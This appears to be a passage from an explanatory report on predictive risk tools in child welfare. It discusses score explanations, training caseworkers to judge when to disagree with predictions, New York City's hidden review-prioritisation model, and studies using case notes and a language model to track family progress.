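Two other designs showed how uncertain the score was. One drew a probability curve over the scale from 1 to 20. A few people thought it might help in borderline cases, but two supervisors would have read only the curve's peak, and one screener expected to be more confused. Staff preferred the other design, which warned that a referral was unusual and gave the reasons, such as the lack of a named perpetrator. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural problems and a low score, whose records were missing because the child had received services in another county. A warning could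 help in such a case, but only if the tool can detect that records are missing, and a family with records elsewhere may look the same in the tool's data as a family with no history.

Screeners also rarely find out what happened after a decision, a problem that feedback would address. One screener liked the idea and imagined a friendly contest with colleagues, but another screener and a supervisor feared that managers would use the results against them. Staff also doubted that removal or a new referral was a fair test of a decision. A supervisor suggested counting only events within 90 days, because a child might enter care a year later for a reason no screener could have foreseen, such as a single mother's death. A shorter period would make the feedback fairer to screeners, but it would leave out most of the two years covered by the tool's predictions.

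### More confidence without better decisions

Workers in both studies wanted reasons for the score, but a reason can make a score more convincing without helping the worker tell whether it is right. Suppose the score and the worker's judgement point to different decisions in 100 referrals, and the score is right in 50 of them.

| | Follows the score when it is right | Follows the score when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
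|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Explanation makes every score more convincing | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Explanation makes only correct scores more convincing | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

In the second row, workers trust the score more and may feel surer of their decisions, but they make just as many mistakes. An explanation has to help them distinguish good scores from bad ones. (If the score were right in most of these referrals, following it more often would help even without that ability, but so would a simple instruction to follow it.)

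Explanations like the ones in Sibyl do not necessarily provide that help, because they describe how the model reached its prediction, and the list of contributing facts may look sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely too much on a program's output, even when it contained large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. The way an explanation is presented can matter too. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) cites research on food choices in which explanations that explicitly compared two meals persuaded more people to pick the healthier one than explanations with the same information but no comparison. A well-presented explanation could make a bad recommendation more persuasive as well as a good one.

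Workers may also count the same evidence twice. Ten red bars can look like ten pieces of evidence even if they all result from a few incidents that the worker has already read about. A list with "earlier referrals" at the top might make a worker who has counted the family's history twice more confident in the result. Or the worker might realise from the list that the score already includes those referrals, and stop adding them again. Neither study of child-welfare staff tested which of these happens.

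An explanation would make some errors easier to catch. During the Allegheny software fault, a page like Case-Specific Details might have listed "no earlier referrals" for a case whose file showed three, and a screener could have reported the fault. Such a page would help much less with wrong weights, because a screener has no way to check them.

To test whether explanations help, researchers could give screeners old referrals with some correct scores and some deliberately wrong ones, and show explanations of the scores to a randomly chosen group. They could then compare how often screeners with and without explanations followed the wrong scores, and how often the screeners in each group agreed with each other. Because the referrals would be old, the screeners' decisions wouldn't affect any child.

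### Practice in judging when to disagree

An agency can also train workers before they see a score. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, tested such training in a randomised online experiment on screening reports of child maltreatment. Novices practised making many decisions with an AI prediction in a short time, with no consequences for real families. The training aimed to develop "critical use", which the researchers define as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

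After practice, the novices disagreed with the predictions in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had used the account of each case, which the model could not read, to learn when to rely on its predictions. The worker in the example of the boy with a bruise needed the same skill.

The experiment measured decisions as well as opinions, which makes it more informative than the interviews. But it compared novices' decisions with those of experienced workers, not with what later happened to children. The researchers chose this standard because, they argue, no recorded outcome in social work matches both what the model predicts and what the worker is trying to decide. However, experienced workers can be wrong. In Douglas County, they often explained away high scores with reasons that did not hold up. Training that taught novices to do the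 same would bring their decisions closer to those of experienced workers without making children safer.

The training may be more promising as a way to improve consistency. If practice taught workers to depart from the score for similar reasons, they would give it more similar weights and disagree less when a score was surprising. Researchers could check this by giving several trainees the same referral before and after practice.

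Practice exercises could also be more useful than a lecture. After Douglas County's training, some caseworkers still did not know which records the model used. Short exercises in which workers decide whether a score already includes a particular fact would quickly reveal such misunderstandings. An online experiment cannot show how long the effect of training would last in a busy office, where a worker's supervisor and colleagues may have different habits.

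### New York City's hidden score

New York City's Administration for Children's Services avoids asking caseworkers to interpret a score. On the tenth day of an investigation, a model estimates, for each child, the chance that the agency will confirm an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is that of the child at highest risk. A quality assurance unit then reviews the highest-scoring investigations, a use of the tool that began in May 2018 (New York City, 2025). The unit can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6% (New York City, 2024).

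The score thus determines where experienced staff spend their time, much as in Northampton County and the counties that Eiermann studied. A risk score is better suited to this use than to screening decisions. A reviewer can read the file and raise specific concerns, such as an interview that nobody has done, and a caseworker can act on those more easily than on a number.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reported that ACS did not tell parents, their lawyers or even caseworkers that it was using the algorithm, according to a summary by Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents. A caseworker who does not know about a score cannot point out that it rests on a mistaken record, whereas Allegheny screeners could at least notice when a score looked odd. Caseworkers in New York may also guess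 that a review means someone considers the family dangerous, and become more cautious without knowing why the case was chosen.

The system has grown since 2018. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical article from August, counts six algorithms at the agency. The agency says they only prioritise cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. According to the Social Science Research Council, the agency also uses predictions to evaluate the organisations it pays to provide services, by comparing families' scores with the providers' results. City law requires agencies to disclose such tools every year, and NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) says a record number of agencies disclosed a record number of tools for 2025. Defector criticises the disclosures for giving little detail about the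 data behind the child-welfare algorithms or how caseworkers use them.

The original model has 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and earlier investigations that confirmed nothing. An internal audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences in risk and partly to bias. A review might help a family if it finds that an investigator has overlooked something or is being unfair. But if reviews mainly lead to more scrutiny, groups that the model ranks too high will face a disproportionate share of it.

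The city uses this tool in live cases, but that does not show that it improves decisions. As with the tools Eiermann studied, counting later confirmed abuse could be misleading, because closer review tends to uncover more of it. A fairer test would use hospital records to measure harm, and compare investigations that ranked just high enough for a review with those that just missed one. The two groups should be very similar, and the cut-off already exists because the unit can review only a limited number of investigations.

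### What case notes add to a prediction

Instead of explaining a score, researchers could try to add more of what workers know to it. Much of that knowledge is in case notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* found that notes in Washington State often described risks that the form about the same family did not show.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether adding case notes to assessment scores improved predictions about whether children would go home to their parents. They used records from an agency in the American Midwest, including notes on 277 families. The scores came from the AAPI, in which parents rate their own attitudes to parenting, and the NCFAS, in which a caseworker rates how well the family functions. A program measured how much of each family's notes dealt with each of 19 topics, such as arranging visits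 or getting furniture. The researchers trained models on different combinations of scores and topics, then tested them on families not used in the training.

The table shows four of the models, all random forests, which combine many decision trees. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Information used | Overall accuracy | Families not reunited that the model identified |
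|---|---|---|
| AAPI scores | 86.4% | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| NCFAS scores | 80.6% | 9.1% (1 of 11) |
| Topics in the notes | 70.2% | 35.7% (5 of 14) |
| Both scores and the topics | 80.0% | 0% (0 of 7) |

The most accurate model was right 86.4% of the time, no better than predicting that every family would reunite, since 38 of the 44 families in its test group did. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither scores nor notes predict these outcomes well, and that agencies should move away from predictive algorithms and use notes to understand the context of a case.

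The first part of that conclusion seems right for these assessments. Parents who want their children back have a reason to rate themselves well, and the caseworkers belonged to a team whose job was to reunite families. But the results do not show that notes are better than scores. The notes model found five of 14 families and the AAPI model one of six, a difference that could easily be chance. The notes model also wrongly flagged 16 families who did reunite, bringing its total to 21 of 84 families. Picking 21 families at random would have found three or four of the 14 on average.

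They also do not show that notes contain little useful information. A topic model can detect that a note is about a visit, but not that the mother arrived sober or that the child hid from her. Reducing the notes to 19 proportions removes most of what a colleague would look for in them. The scores and notes also ran up to the end of each family's case, so even a successful model could not have given workers a forecast at the start. The study analysed old records and no workers used the predictions, so it did not test whether notes would help someone reconcile a score with their own judgement.

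### A language model that looks for progress

A language model can read whole sentences, so it might preserve more of what a caseworker wrote. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried one at a large Canadian child-welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used it to find notes that showed work on the activities in a family's service plan, such as a father learning to control his anger, rather than to produce a risk score.

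The researchers ran Llama 3.1, a small model, on local computers so that private records never left them. For each note and activity, the model generated a summary and then a "yes" or "no" for whether the note showed progress. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 closed cases to check the answers, and asked two colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

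| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did best on short, simple cases, but the agency most wanted to understand the long ones. The rates in the table imply that about a third of the notes the model marked as relevant in the longest cases were irrelevant, compared with about a fifth in the shortest. A supervisor who relied on the model could think a family was making progress when its caseworker was dealing with something else.

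Some mistakes had simple causes. The researchers had removed people's names, so if the plan required one parent to do something, the model might count a note about anyone doing it. It treated almost any mention of support as work on a family's "support system". It also missed a note about a mother's stay in a psychiatric hospital because it did not recognize the hospital's initials or the name of a legal form. A stronger model with access to names and a list of local terms would probably avoid many of these errors. Much stronger models exist in 2026, but an agency may not be willing to send private records to an outside company.

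The plans caused other difficulties. In long cases, new problems often made the original goals out of date. If a plan called for a parent to spend time with a child and the parent was then put under house arrest, the notes would cover other matters until someone revised the plan. Even a perfect reading of the notes would show only that work on the old goal had stopped, though that could be a useful prompt to write a new plan.

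The researchers did not give the tool to caseworkers or test whether it changed decisions. The only practitioners to comment on it were the two colleagues at the agency, who were also co-authors. They saw more value in following a case through its notes than in a single predicted risk, but they had helped to design the study, and front-line workers may disagree. Some might welcome help with a file of several hundred notes, while others might suspect that managers would use the tool to monitor them, as some Allegheny staff feared would happen with feedback.

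The study measured the model's agreement with one reader, which is not quite the same as accuracy. In one case, the plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the parents kept arguing and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. The agency's co-authors thought managers might not count this as work on the plan because mediation was not the caseworker's job. They thought it could also count, since caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family. The model's kappa of 0.47 in the longest cases would look respectable if two caseworkers labelling the same notes reached only 0.5, but poor if they reached 0.9.
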